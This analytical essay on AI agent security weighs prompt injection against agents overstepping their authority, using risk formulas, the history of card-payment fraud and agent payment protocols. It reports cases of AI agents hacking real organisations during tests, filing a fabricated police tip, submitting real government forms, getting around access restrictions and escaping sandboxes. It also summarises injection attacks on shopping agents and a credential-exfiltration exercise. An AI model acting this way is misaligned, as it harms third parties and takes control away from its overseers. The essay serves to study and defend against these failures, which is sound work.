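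*M* is the number of tasks the agent does in a year, *e* is the share of tasks in which it oversteps and causes harm, and *K* is the average loss when it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the mail agent worth $500 a year to its user does 2,000 tasks a year, causes harm by overstepping in one task in 1,000, and costs her $300 each time. She would lose $600 a year, so the permission would cost her more than it was worth even if no injection ever succeeded.

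### Overstepping in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI apologised because one of its agents had hacked an Australian health data portal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police* calls the hack the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website. The agent accessed private data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026).

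On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the security tests in which this happened. Claude had to break into made-up companies. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the models obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

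Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had some reason to think their targets were fake. In September it revised that view and disclosed a fourth incident. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm. One model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

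These tests are a poor guide to how often a mail assistant would overstep, because the prompts told the models to attack something and the models ran without the released products' safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the models weren't following a stranger's instructions, so better resistance to injection would not have protected the three organisations.

The cases Anthropic reported in October are closer to what customers ask agents to do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have, and others in which it worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The false police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry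 them out. One page, about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, had a form for tips, and the model made up a sighting and submitted it. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police reveals how digital agents* explains that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms.

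In another case, a research model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model submitted the form on the real website. A State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 visa applications, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

Anthropic says these cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right, but outside factors limited the impact, rather than the agents' restraint. A spam filter caught the police tip, and the State Department didn't process the visa applications because they were incomplete. Anthropic found the tip more than two months after the model sent it.

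Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all the simple injections in Ma and colleagues' tests. A company that let it fill in forms because of that result would have learned nothing about how readily it would invent a witness statement.

Ordinary test tasks may also miss this kind of failure, because some of these agents overstepped after hitting an obstacle, such as a target they couldn't reach or a form that wouldn't load. PhillyVoice reports that Anthropic attributes this to persistence, meaning that when the model can't finish a task as instructed, it looks for a workaround instead of stopping to ask. A test in which every form loads would therefore underestimate *e*. Anthropic concedes that before these incidents, its tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one.

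### Whether the two properties improve together

If agents that are harder to hijack also overstepped less, a good injection score would be indirect evidence of good behaviour generally. There is some reason to expect this, since both require an agent to keep track of what its principals want. But injection training could also make agents less restrained. In OpenAI's self-play exercises, a defender earns its reward by completing the original task despite the attack, and Anthropic blames the October cases on too much determination to complete the task. This is speculation, and the measured results are mixed.

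The table compares two Anthropic models. The injection rates are for single attempts without extra safeguards. The last row comes from a simulation of the July incident in which Mythos 5, one of the models involved, had published malicious software.

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Browser injections that succeeded | 29.7% | 3.70% |
| Coding injections that succeeded | 0.45% | 0.56% |
| Attempts to get round restrictions in internal use | Comparable to Opus 5 | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |
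| Severely harmful action in the simulated incident | About 80% of the time | About 30% of the time |

Resistance to injection can apparently improve without a matching improvement in a model's restraint in its own actions. In the browser results, resistance improved about eightfold between the two models, but Anthropic calls their rates of attempts to get round restrictions comparable. The browser results and the simulated incident, taken alone, would suggest that resistance and restraint improve together. Two models are too few to settle the question. Anthropic is also cautious about the simulated incident, because the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation.

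The 0.01% figure could understate the share of tasks affected, because it is a share of completions (single responses from the model), and an agent may produce dozens of them in one task. At 50 completions per task, up to one task in 200 could be affected. Many of these attempts probably did no harm, and Anthropic says they were aimed at finishing the user's task.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra are the best evidence that a developer can improve injection resistance and reduce unintended outcomes at the same time. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra followed far fewer injections than earlier models and caused far fewer unintended outcomes in the simulated offices, even without the written confirmation policy. These results don't show that one improvement caused the other, since a new model differs from the last in many ways. The more powerful version of Astra that OpenAI shelved misled users too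 readily, a fault that no injection test would measure.

Anthropic's investigation suggests that developers can train directly against overstepping. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a test the model hadn't trained on, and Anthropic thinks this may explain some of the improvement in its newest models. A buyer still needs separate figures for injection resistance and overstepping.

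### Judging an action by who authorised it

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a definition of agent security that covers both problems. They argue that most defences and tests ask whether an action looks harmful, when they should ask whether somebody with the authority to do so approved it. Before each step, the system should check four things:

- Source authorisation: may whoever issued this command give the agent commands?
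- Task alignment: has someone with authority approved the agent's overall goal?
- Action alignment: does this action serve the goal without exceeding what the goal allows?
- Data isolation: may this information go where the action would send it?

Indirect injection violates source authorisation, because a web page or an email has no authority over the agent. Overstepping usually violates task alignment or action alignment. For example, an agent that deletes a production database to free up storage is pursuing its user's goal, but the user didn't authorise the deletion.

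One of the injection tasks in AgentDojo tells the agent to forward a Facebook security code to an outside address. Siu and colleagues point out that a user might make the same request to share a login with her partner. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish the two cases. Under their proposal, the agent would handle both correctly, sending the code if the user asked for it and refusing if the request came from an email.

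The proposal works less well once the user delegates some authority. Suppose she tells the agent to send her husband a login code whenever he emails to ask for one. His email is now a legitimate source of that command. If a thief takes over his account, the thief's request comes from the same address and asks for the same action, so the agent sends the thief the code. Judging a command by its sender instead of its wording is an improvement, because software can often check identity. But the proposal can't protect the user if that check is wrong.

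It also works poorly for the police tip, which an automated check could pass on all four counts. Anthropic had set the task, inventing and completing practice tasks was an authorised goal, submitting the form served that goal, and the tip contained no private data. Siu and colleagues could fairly reply that permission to practise on web forms doesn't cover making a false report to the police, just as permission to free up storage doesn't cover destroying a database. But the check would then have to apply a limit that nobody had written down.

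The evidence behind the proposal is thin. One of the researchers thought of a legitimate reason for each of the 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a test bed for web agents. This shows that each task could be innocent, but not that innocent versions are common. One task moves $30,000 in transfers of under $10,000 each, which the researcher explains as staying within daily limits while moving money for a down payment. Such a request deserves suspicion even when its wording doesn't prove an attack, so content filters still have some value. Siu and colleagues also don't test a working system. When they consider the objection that nobody can reliably track all four properties, they reply that rough versions of each check already exist and that a system can flag a doubtful action without blocking it.

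### Which safeguards address which problem

| Safeguard | Against injection | Against overstepping |
|---|---|---|
| Injection training | Makes the model less likely to obey | Little direct effect |
| Probes on incoming content | Catch some attacks | None, as there is no injected text to find |
| Data-flow tracking, as in CaMeL | Stops untrusted text from changing the plan | Partial, as the model could write a bad plan |
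| Classifiers that review actions | Catch many harmful actions | Catch many harmful actions |
| Human approval | Works if the user reads the prompt and can spot the harm | Works on the same terms |
| Sandboxes, narrow permissions and spending caps | Limit the damage | Limit the damage, unless the agent gets round them |

Containment covers both problems mainly because a password that never enters the sandbox can't leak from there, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model itself (Anthropic, *How we contain Claude across products*).

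Containment also helps when an attacker deceives the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also told it to send out cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training a model to distrust web pages and emails does little to prevent this, because the instruction came from the person it is supposed to obey. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the attack.

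Anthropic found that auto mode's classifiers, which review an agent's actions, would have blocked two of the three July incidents. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. That is a good reason to hide the agent's explanations from its reviewer, as auto mode does.

Overstepping is harder to contain than a simple injection, because the agent may treat the limit as an obstacle to its task. Anthropic says Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a job, and that more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions nobody thought to write down. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed that month required no escape, because the connection was already open.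 Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

A developer can reduce this strain by giving the agent fewer choices. The hospital's agent writes only the covering note, so it cannot choose the wrong patient's record, even if a stranger asks for that record by email or the agent misreads the doctor's request.

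## What the history of online payment security shows

A bank can often return money that an agent has wrongly spent, but a hospital can't recall a patient's record once an agent has sent it to a stranger. People also tend to look to payments for a precedent. The usual story is that shoppers in the 1990s wouldn't type card numbers into websites until encryption protected them, and that online shopping then took off. By the same reasoning, people will let agents shop for them once agents resist prompt injection.

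Online shopping grew alongside a good deal of fraud, and US law had capped cardholders' losses long before the web existed. These facts cast doubt on the story that better security led people to shop online, which would otherwise be good evidence for the prediction that better security will lead people to give AI agents more access.

### SSL and the first online shops

A card number sent over the internet passes through computers that neither the buyer nor the shop controls, and whoever controls one of them could copy it. Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) prevents this by encrypting the number in the buyer's browser so that only the shop's server can read it. The browser also checks the server's certificate to make sure it has reached the real shop.

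Netscape, which developed SSL, released its browser and a server with SSL on 15 December 1994. In the press release announcing them, *Netscape Communications ships 1.0 products*, Andreessen (1994) declared that the internet was "now open for business". Many experts at the time regarded strong encryption as a necessary first step towards widespread online shopping, a view similar to the claim that AI agents must resist prompt injection before they are given access and permissions.

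Shops paid Netscape $5,000 for a server that could handle secure card payments, compared with $1,495 for a basic one, according to Fortune's *The Rise of Netscape*. Shoppers paid nothing and hardly had to do anything. In *Economics, Psychology, and Sociology of Security*, Odlyzko attributes much of SSL's success to the fact that its workings were hidden from users.

It is hard to tell how much SSL contributed to the growth of online shopping, because it arrived so early that there was little unencrypted shopping to compare with. It may well have been necessary, but it didn't stop fraud, because it protects a card number on its way to the shop but doesn't verify that the person typing it owns the card. ClickZ's *Security and the Single Store* says the real danger was buyers with stolen cards, who ordered goods for delivery to a box across the country. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Protecting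 E-Commerce Systems* likewise says the most likely attacks on online businesses don't exploit weaknesses in the internet's protocols.

### The $50 limit

In 1970, 24 years before Netscape's release, Congress limited how much US credit-card holders could lose to unauthorised use. The law, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, sets the limit at $50, and at nothing for charges made after the cardholder reports the problem to the issuer. If the issuer wants the cardholder to pay, it has to prove that the use was authorised. An American who typed her card number into a website in 1995 therefore risked very little of her own money, with or without encryption. Card companies later offered "zero liability" programmes that removed even the $50, at the merchants' expense, according to a column in Digital Transactions.

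Anderson recalls in *Security Economics* (2012) that when the economist Hal Varian was studying the online payment systems that competed before PayPal won, he saw the assignment of liability as critical to the growth of credit cards. Anderson had wondered why US banks spent less on security than British banks, although they bore more of the losses from card fraud. His explanation was that British banks could more easily blame the customer, so their staff had less reason to prevent fraud and grew careless. On this view, it matters that the party who bears the losses can also reduce them.

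Shoppers seem to care about both security and liability. In a survey reported by eWeek, 80% of respondents said they would view an online shop more positively if it improved its security, and 81% if it offered zero liability for identity theft. People's answers to such questions are a poor guide to what they do, but these results don't support the idea that security matters much more to shoppers than who pays for identity theft.

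The $50 limit helps to explain why shoppers tolerated the fraud that SSL didn't prevent, but not why online shopping began in the 1990s, since the limit was already more than two decades old by then.

### SET and 3-D Secure

Card companies tried to stop the use of stolen card numbers with a much stronger system, Secure Electronic Transaction, or SET. The buyer, the shop and the bank each needed a digital certificate. The buyer's software signed the order and the payment instructions together but encrypted them separately, which hid the card number from the shop and the details of the order from the bank. A thief with only the card number couldn't have produced the signature.

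SET failed. In Australia, three of the four biggest banks wanted to see more consumer demand before supporting it, while merchants said that demand wouldn't come until the banks supported it, as Natasha David reported in *Get ready, SET, wait*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Secure Electronic Transaction (SET)*, the main obstacle was that bankers and merchants felt fraud wasn't bad enough to justify the trouble. Jarupunphol and Mitchell argue in *Implementation Aspects of SET/EMV* that fear of fraud did make consumers reluctant to shop online and that SET would have protected them effectively, and they blame its failure on implementation problems. If they are right about the fear, SET is an even worse precedent for the claim that robust agents will unlock agent commerce, because a real worry and an effective remedy still weren't enough to get it adopted.

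A weaker system, 3-D Secure, did spread. Visa and Mastercard sold it as "Verified by Visa" and "SecureCode". The buyer's bank asks her to prove her identity, originally with a password, before the payment goes through. In Schneier on Security's *Online Credit/Debit Card Security Failure*, Anderson reports that he and Steven Murdoch found fault with nearly all of its engineering, and that it was becoming an easy target for phishing. It still had more than 200 million registered cardholders, because merchants who used it could pass liability for fraud back to the bank. The banks could in turn try to pass it on to the cardholder.

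The incentive had limits, though. A password request gives buyers another chance to abandon a purchase, so a shop that adopts 3-D Secure may lose honest customers as well as thieves. The Digital Transactions column cites Visa's own forecast that the system would cover no more than 10% of transactions within a few years.

### Fraud continued while sales grew

Most shops relied on cheaper methods. Fraud-scoring software estimates the chance that an order is fraudulent from signs such as a delivery address far from the cardholder's home. The shop can then decide which risks are worth taking. If it earns a profit *m* on an honest sale and loses goods worth *c* on a fraudulent one, it should accept an order when:

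(1 − *p*) × *m* > *p* × *c*

Here *p* is the chance of fraud. A shop that makes a $20 profit on goods that cost it $80 should accept an order if the chance of fraud is below 20%. A shop that accepted only orders it was nearly certain were legitimate would turn away a lot of profitable customers.

The card networks also made rules for merchants. In 2004, a decade after people began shopping online, they introduced the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. It requires businesses to protect the card numbers they handle and forbids them to keep a card's security code after a payment.

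CyberSource, which sells fraud-scoring software, surveyed North American merchants every year. According to The Green Sheet's *The worldwide fraud web exposed* (2010), merchants lost 3.6% of their online revenue to fraud in 2000 and 1.8% in 2004. The table gives later figures from the same surveys, as reported by Digital Transactions' *Despite the Recession, Online Fraud Takes a Dip in 2009*, PaymentsJournal's *CyberSource 2012 Fraud Survey* and Digital Commerce 360. The last column estimates total online sales as the loss divided by the rate.

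| Year | Revenue lost to fraud | Share of online revenue | Implied online sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $3.7 billion | 1.4% | $264 billion |
| 2008 | $4.0 billion | 1.4% | $286 billion |
| 2009 | $3.3 billion | 1.2% | $275 billion |
| 2010 | $2.7 billion | 0.9% | $300 billion |
| 2011 | $3.4 billion | 1.0% | $340 billion |

Sales grew by more than a quarter in four years while merchants lost billions of dollars a year. Because the rates are rounded, the sales estimate for any single year could be off by several per cent, but that is too little to cancel the growth. In 2010, 1.9% of the orders British merchants accepted turned out to be fraudulent, compared with 0.9% in North America, according to CyberSource's *Visa eCommerce Fraud Report A Mixed Bag* (2011).

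These percentages measure the share of all revenue that thieves took, and nearly all orders came from honest customers. They aren't comparable to an agent's attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed.

Fraud fell sharply as a share of revenue between 2000 and 2010, so security was improving. But merchants and shoppers didn't wait for this improvement to start trading online. They could accept the risk because shoppers' losses were capped, banks could reverse charges, and much of the cost fell on merchants, who could refuse suspicious orders.

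### How a cap changes the rate a user can accept

The same reasoning changes the break-even attack success rate for an agent. If the most a user can lose to one attack is *C*, her expected yearly loss is:

*N* × *a* × *s* × min(*L*, *C*)

The payment agent in the earlier example was worth $200 a year to its user and faced five attacks a year, each of which would cost her $300 if it succeeded. Without a cap on her losses, she broke even when 13% of attacks succeeded. With a cap of $50 per theft, she would break even at 80%, so she could sensibly use an agent that followed most of the injections it encountered.

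The card issuer or merchant would then pay the other $250 per theft. If 80% of attacks succeeded, that would come to $1,000 a year for this one user, and no issuer would accept that for long. The yearly loss would be about $39 at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%, and $2.50 at the 0.2% measured for Opus 5. So resistance still matters when the user is protected, but mainly to the issuer or merchant, who can compare thousands of agents and refuse payments from the worst ones, neither of which a user can easily do.

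Whether people get to use payment agents depends on who bears the losses as well as how often attacks succeed. A bank might allow an agent that a careful user would reject if she had to pay for its mistakes herself.

### What a signed mandate restricts

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed on the assumption that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker, according to its *Security and Privacy Considerations*. Its designers try to limit what a hijacked agent can spend.

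The limits come from mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the final purchase on a screen that no language model controls, and signs it. If she will be away, she signs an "open" mandate in advance that limits what the agent may buy.

Suppose a user wants headphones for under $150 from one of three named shops, by tonight. The agent reads a malicious page and tries to buy $900 of gift cards from the attacker's shop. It must sign a "closed" mandate for that purchase and present it with the user's "open" one. The company that holds her card details compares the two in ordinary software, so the payment fails even if the agent fully obeys the attacker. The company finds the wrong shop and the wrong amount, and refuses to release a payment credential.

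An attacker could try to get around the limit by making the agent buy $149 headphones several times with the same mandate. AP2 forbids agents from reusing a mandate this way, but a hijacked agent is likely to break that rule. The payment companies may reject repeated purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The most she could lose is therefore the mandate's limit multiplied by the number of purchases that go through.

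The mandate also provides no check on what the agent buys within its limits. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi and colleagues, 2026) points out that mandates in the first version of AP2 protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning behind it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested three attacks that a dishonest merchant could hide in a product description. The tests used the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents run on by default.

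In 90% of attempts, an injected instruction made the agent look up another user's payment methods. In 56% of attempts, a second attack made the agent assemble a basket that didn't match what the user had seen. The third attack contained no instruction, only a factual claim, for instance about stock, which led the agent to choose a more expensive product in 73.3% of attempts. Every signature remained valid. The third attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of the two models tested from other companies, so training can apparently help even when there is no instruction to ignore.

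Louck and colleagues also found that AP2's sample agent for users who are present left the mandate's constraints empty, and that the software treats an empty list of constraints as satisfied. This matters less if the user reads the final purchase carefully. Their defence stops the first attack by tying each lookup of payment methods to the session that requested it, so the agent can't name another user's account. It stops the second by checking the basket against the listing the agent saw. For the third, it can only show the user any spending she didn't authorise and ask her to confirm it.

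Like SET, AP2 relies on signatures from several parties and links the order to the payment without showing every party everything. It also needs shops, banks and agent developers to adopt it at about the same time, and SET never achieved that kind of coordinated adoption.

### Tokens, virtual cards and adoption by late 2026

Mastercard and Visa limit agents mainly through the payment credential. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched on 29 April 2025, gives a registered agent a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent and user. Visa announced a similar programme the next day (Vorniceanu, 2026, *The road to agentic commerce*). In September 2026 Mastercard added a virtual card that lets an agent buy things without asking each time. The user can cap spending on the card, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots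 at checkout*).

According to Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?*, OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol handles checkout at participating merchants. Stripe's payment token for the protocol works at only one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. If a hijacked agent leaked the token to a thief, the user would therefore lose much less than if it leaked a card number. The agent could still buy something the user didn't want from that shop.

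Adoption of agent payment protocols was modest by late 2026. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, built their own test version of AP2 because they found no complete public deployment to study. They catalogued 48 threats to it and rated eight high. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April, and in July the search-software company Lumar described it as being in early pilots. Visa's programme had more than 140 participants when it was extended to merchants and their payment companies on 18 November, but they were still testing. The OpenAI and Stripe protocol reaches only the merchants that join it. PYMNTS, in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), doubts that any one standard will win.

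Consumers haven't shown much enthusiasm for letting agents buy things either. Sataua reports a survey in which only 7% of British and American fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without their approval, even under conditions they had set. ACI Worldwide, the payments company that commissioned the survey, thinks people enjoy making the final click. If so, neither better resistance to prompt injection nor better liability rules would change their minds. A Mastercard executive said in PYMNTS's *Mastercard* (2026) that consumers are using agents to search but "stopping at the recommendations".

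### Who pays for a hijacked agent's purchase

Limits on a token or mandate cap the loss, but they don't determine who bears it. AP2's designers warned in their first version that unclear liability would make banks, merchants and users hesitate to adopt it, then left each payment network to write its own liability rules. When Sataua asked Mastercard who would be responsible for an agent's incorrect or fraudulent purchase, the company pointed to Verifiable Intent, its record of what the user authorised, but didn't name anyone.

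The existing $50 limit may not protect the user, because it covers only unauthorised use and she gave the agent permission to pay. According to America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*, a person allowed to use someone else's card can remain authorised even if they use it for a purpose other than the one agreed. If courts treated software the same way, a purchase by a hijacked agent could count as authorised.

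*The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, points out that card networks never planned for a delegate who acts while the cardholder is absent. Courts have had to deal with human delegates, as in *Minskoff v. American Express Travel Related Services Company Inc* (OpenJurist), where an employee had run up hundreds of thousands of dollars on company cards. Her employer sued to recover $276,334 he had paid. The first court ruled against him, but the appeals court held that his failure to check his statements had given her apparent authority for later charges, though not for the earliest ones. A user who never checks what her AI agent buys could face the same argument.

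A signed mandate could weaken a user's position in a dispute. The law requires the issuer to prove that she authorised a purchase, and a mandate with her signature is very good proof. In AP2's list of possible disputes, when an agent picks the wrong item and the user approves it, the key evidence is her signature on the basket. Holding her to that signature is reasonable if she was careless, but much less so if a merchant wrote a product description to deceive the agent and she had no way to notice.

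Merchants would prefer the agent's provider to be liable, while consumers expect protection whatever happens, according to Karen Webster, the chief executive of PYMNTS. Merchants have a financial interest in this view, but the history of card fraud partly supports it. An agent's developer can train it to resist injection, which neither a merchant nor a cardholder can do. AP2's designers instead want the user, merchant or issuer to be accountable in the vast majority of cases. Issuers can at least refuse to deal with agents that are often hijacked, so making them bear losses might put indirect pressure on developers. The software vendor Robylon reports that American Express has committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents on its network, which would be a step toward assigning losses to issuers.

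### Where the comparison breaks down

SSL offered a mathematical argument that one kind of attacker, who controls the network but lacks the keys, can't read the message. No defence against prompt injection offers this. Designers found errors in the first two versions of SSL, and brought in an experienced protocol designer only for the third, for ten days, according to IETF Journal's *Security Protocol Failures*. But they could find and correct the errors, and the corrected design worked against every attacker of that kind. Training models to resist injection is much more like fraud scoring than like SSL, because it lowers the rate of loss against opponents who keep changing their methods. Commerce managed with fraud scoring only because somebody could absorb the losses from the fraud it missed.

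Absorbing the losses is harder when one injected page can reach many agents. Suppose an insurer covers a million agents, each with a $200 spending cap and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful theft each year. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. If the thefts are independent, the total will stay within about $13,000 of that in 95% of years. If all the agents run on one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $200 million in the other. The average is the same, but a small insurer would not survive the $200 million year. Real losses would probably fall between these two cases. Payment companies could also notice thousands of agents suddenly paying the same stranger and stop the payments.

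Liability rules work worst for permissions that don't involve money, partly because nobody can reverse the theft of an email and partly because the victim may not discover it. A cardholder can see a false charge on her statement, with the amount and the name of whoever took the money. An attacker who copies her email through a hijacked agent may leave nothing for her to find, so she wouldn't know to claim compensation. When victims do discover a leak, compensation can still help them, just as drivers' insurance pays for injuries it can't undo. Having to compensate them would also give developers a strong reason to prevent leaks.

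## Whether better resistance reduces harm or mainly widens autonomy

An insurer that covers losses from hijacked agents can't assume its claims will fall when models get better at resisting injection. Its customers may respond by letting their agents read and do more, and losses from the extra access could offset any reduction from better resistance.

In the formula for expected yearly loss from injection, *N* × *a* × *s* × *L*, better training lowers *s*, the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose that *s* falls by a factor *r*, while exposures multiplied by the average loss (*N* × *L*) grow by a factor *g*. If attackers plant injections in the same share of what agents read, then:

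new loss = old loss × (*g* ÷ *r*)

Expected loss falls only when *g* is smaller than *r*. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5, so *r* is about 8.5. If a user switched to Opus 5 and doubled both what her agent reads and what a thief could take, *g* would be 4 and her expected loss would fall by more than half. If she tripled both, *g* would be 9 and her expected loss would rise slightly.

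The share of exposures that contain an attack could also rise or fall, because attackers gain less from each attempt when models resist but more from each success when agents hold bank logins. If that share doubled, *r* would have to be more than twice *g* for the loss to fall.

### How far the success rate has fallen

The size of *r* depends heavily on the test. The table uses figures that Anthropic published for the same two models, all without safeguards.

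| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, thinking off | 17.44% | 0.41% | 43 |
| Computer use, thinking off | 6.21% | 0.39% | 16 |
| Browser, thinking on | 31.5% | 3.70% | 8.5 |
| Browser, thinking off | 17.8% | 4.30% | 4.1 |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | 2.8 |

A newer model can also be less resistant. Browser attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, a smaller model that Anthropic released before Opus 5. For a customer who moved from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5, *r* would be about 0.25, and her expected loss would quadruple even if she gave the agent no new access.

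These values of *r* describe the models, not the products people use. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the browser tests, always has at least its probes switched on. With auto mode on as well, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. That is too few successes to estimate *r*. If both models had a true success rate of one in 1,290, the chance of seeing no successes against Opus 5 would still be about 37%.

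### How fast agents are gaining access

The evidence on *g* is indirect. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked public tools that connect to agents through MCP. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. The number of MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578. Stein concludes that this growth exposes more to attackers.

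The factor of 175 isn't a good estimate of *g*, though it would outweigh every *r* in the table. A download is an installation, which may lead to thousands of exposures or none, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. MCP was two months old in January 2025, so the count started from almost nothing. Much of the growth probably also came from new users, who add to the insurer's total claims but don't make an existing customer's agent more dangerous.

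Stein's data also end five months before Anthropic released Opus 5, so that model's resistance can't have caused the growth. To judge what resistance does, we have to compare the outcome with what would have happened without it, and last year's losses don't tell us that. Suppose that better resistance multiplies whatever growth would have happened anyway by a further factor *h*. Then:

loss with better resistance ÷ loss without it = *h* ÷ *r*

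For example, suppose *N* × *L* would have grown tenfold without more robust models but grows twelvefold with them, so *h* is 1.2. With an *r* of 8.5, losses rise by about 40% over the year. Without the research they would have risen tenfold, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the research had failed.

Some evidence suggests that *h* is small among people who write code. Anthropic's summary of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases. If people had extended their trust because each new model was harder to hijack, we would expect jumps when new models came out. The study itself suggests that trust built up gradually, and that some users were changing the default settings to suit themselves.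 By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says that before it made auto mode the default, such rules were spreading by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Companies' own decisions, however, suggest that better resistance widens autonomy. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the feature in isolated environments. When Anthropic made it the default in August, it cited injection test results as one reason. Cursor, which makes a coding program, has a similar reviewer called Auto-review, which also became the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of their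 agents' actions blocked.

Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it completed about 25% more code changes. If exposures grew in proportion, *h* would be about 1.25, well below every *r* in the table. But people who were already busy may have been the first to switch, and the figure leaves out any growth in the harm each successful attack could do.

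### Harm that grows with access

An agent with more permissions also has more opportunities to overstep. Suppose a user loses $400 a year to injection and $100 to overstepping (both amounts are invented). She switches to a model with an *r* of 8.5 and expands her agent's access, which makes *g* 4 for both kinds of loss.

| Yearly loss (invented) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | $400 | $188 |
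| Overstepping | $100 | $400 |
| Total | $500 | $588 |

Her injection losses fall by more than half, but her total losses rise. More generally, if injection caused a share *w* of the original losses, the total falls only when:

*g* < 1 ÷ (*w* ÷ *r* + 1 − *w*)

For this user, *w* is 0.8 and the limit on *g* is about 3.4. Perfect resistance would raise the limit only to 5, because the overstepping losses would remain. If injection had caused half of her losses, the limit would be 1.8, and perfect resistance would raise it only to 2. So the smaller injection's share of an agent's total harm, the less new access a gain in resistance can offset.

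The example assumes that the new model oversteps as often as the old one, which is pessimistic, since GPT-6 Astra improved on both problems at once. It also leaves out benefits. A user may well accept an extra $88 a year in losses for an agent that does four times as much work, but a friend whose letters were in the user's mailbox gets no benefit from that work.

### The climber and the chalk

The most general argument that safety work can backfire comes from Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her climb higher. The chalk won't prevent the fall, so giving her some may turn a few broken bones into a death. They argue that AI safety measures likewise make the eventual failure worse if three conditions hold: a serious failure is bound to happen, a more powerful system does more damage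 when it fails, and the measures delay the first failure until the system is more powerful.

Cappelen and colleagues mention resistance to prompt injection as one of the techniques that people should examine in this light, but they don't claim that it does harm. Applied to agents, the argument would be that users only let an easily hijacked agent read mail, which limits the damage when it fails. They would trust a more robust agent with a bank account, and could lose their savings when it eventually failed.

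The argument fits ordinary hijackings poorly because it is only about the first failure, which Cappelen and colleagues define as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. Hijackings are mostly small and frequent, so their total harm matters more than the size of the first one. A climber who falls every week may be better off with chalk if it makes her falls rare enough, which *h* ÷ *r* measures. The argument applies better to a single attack that hijacks thousands of agents on the same day. Such an attack is less likely with better resistance but does more damage when agents have wider access, so it could bankrupt an insurer even if average yearly claims had fallen.

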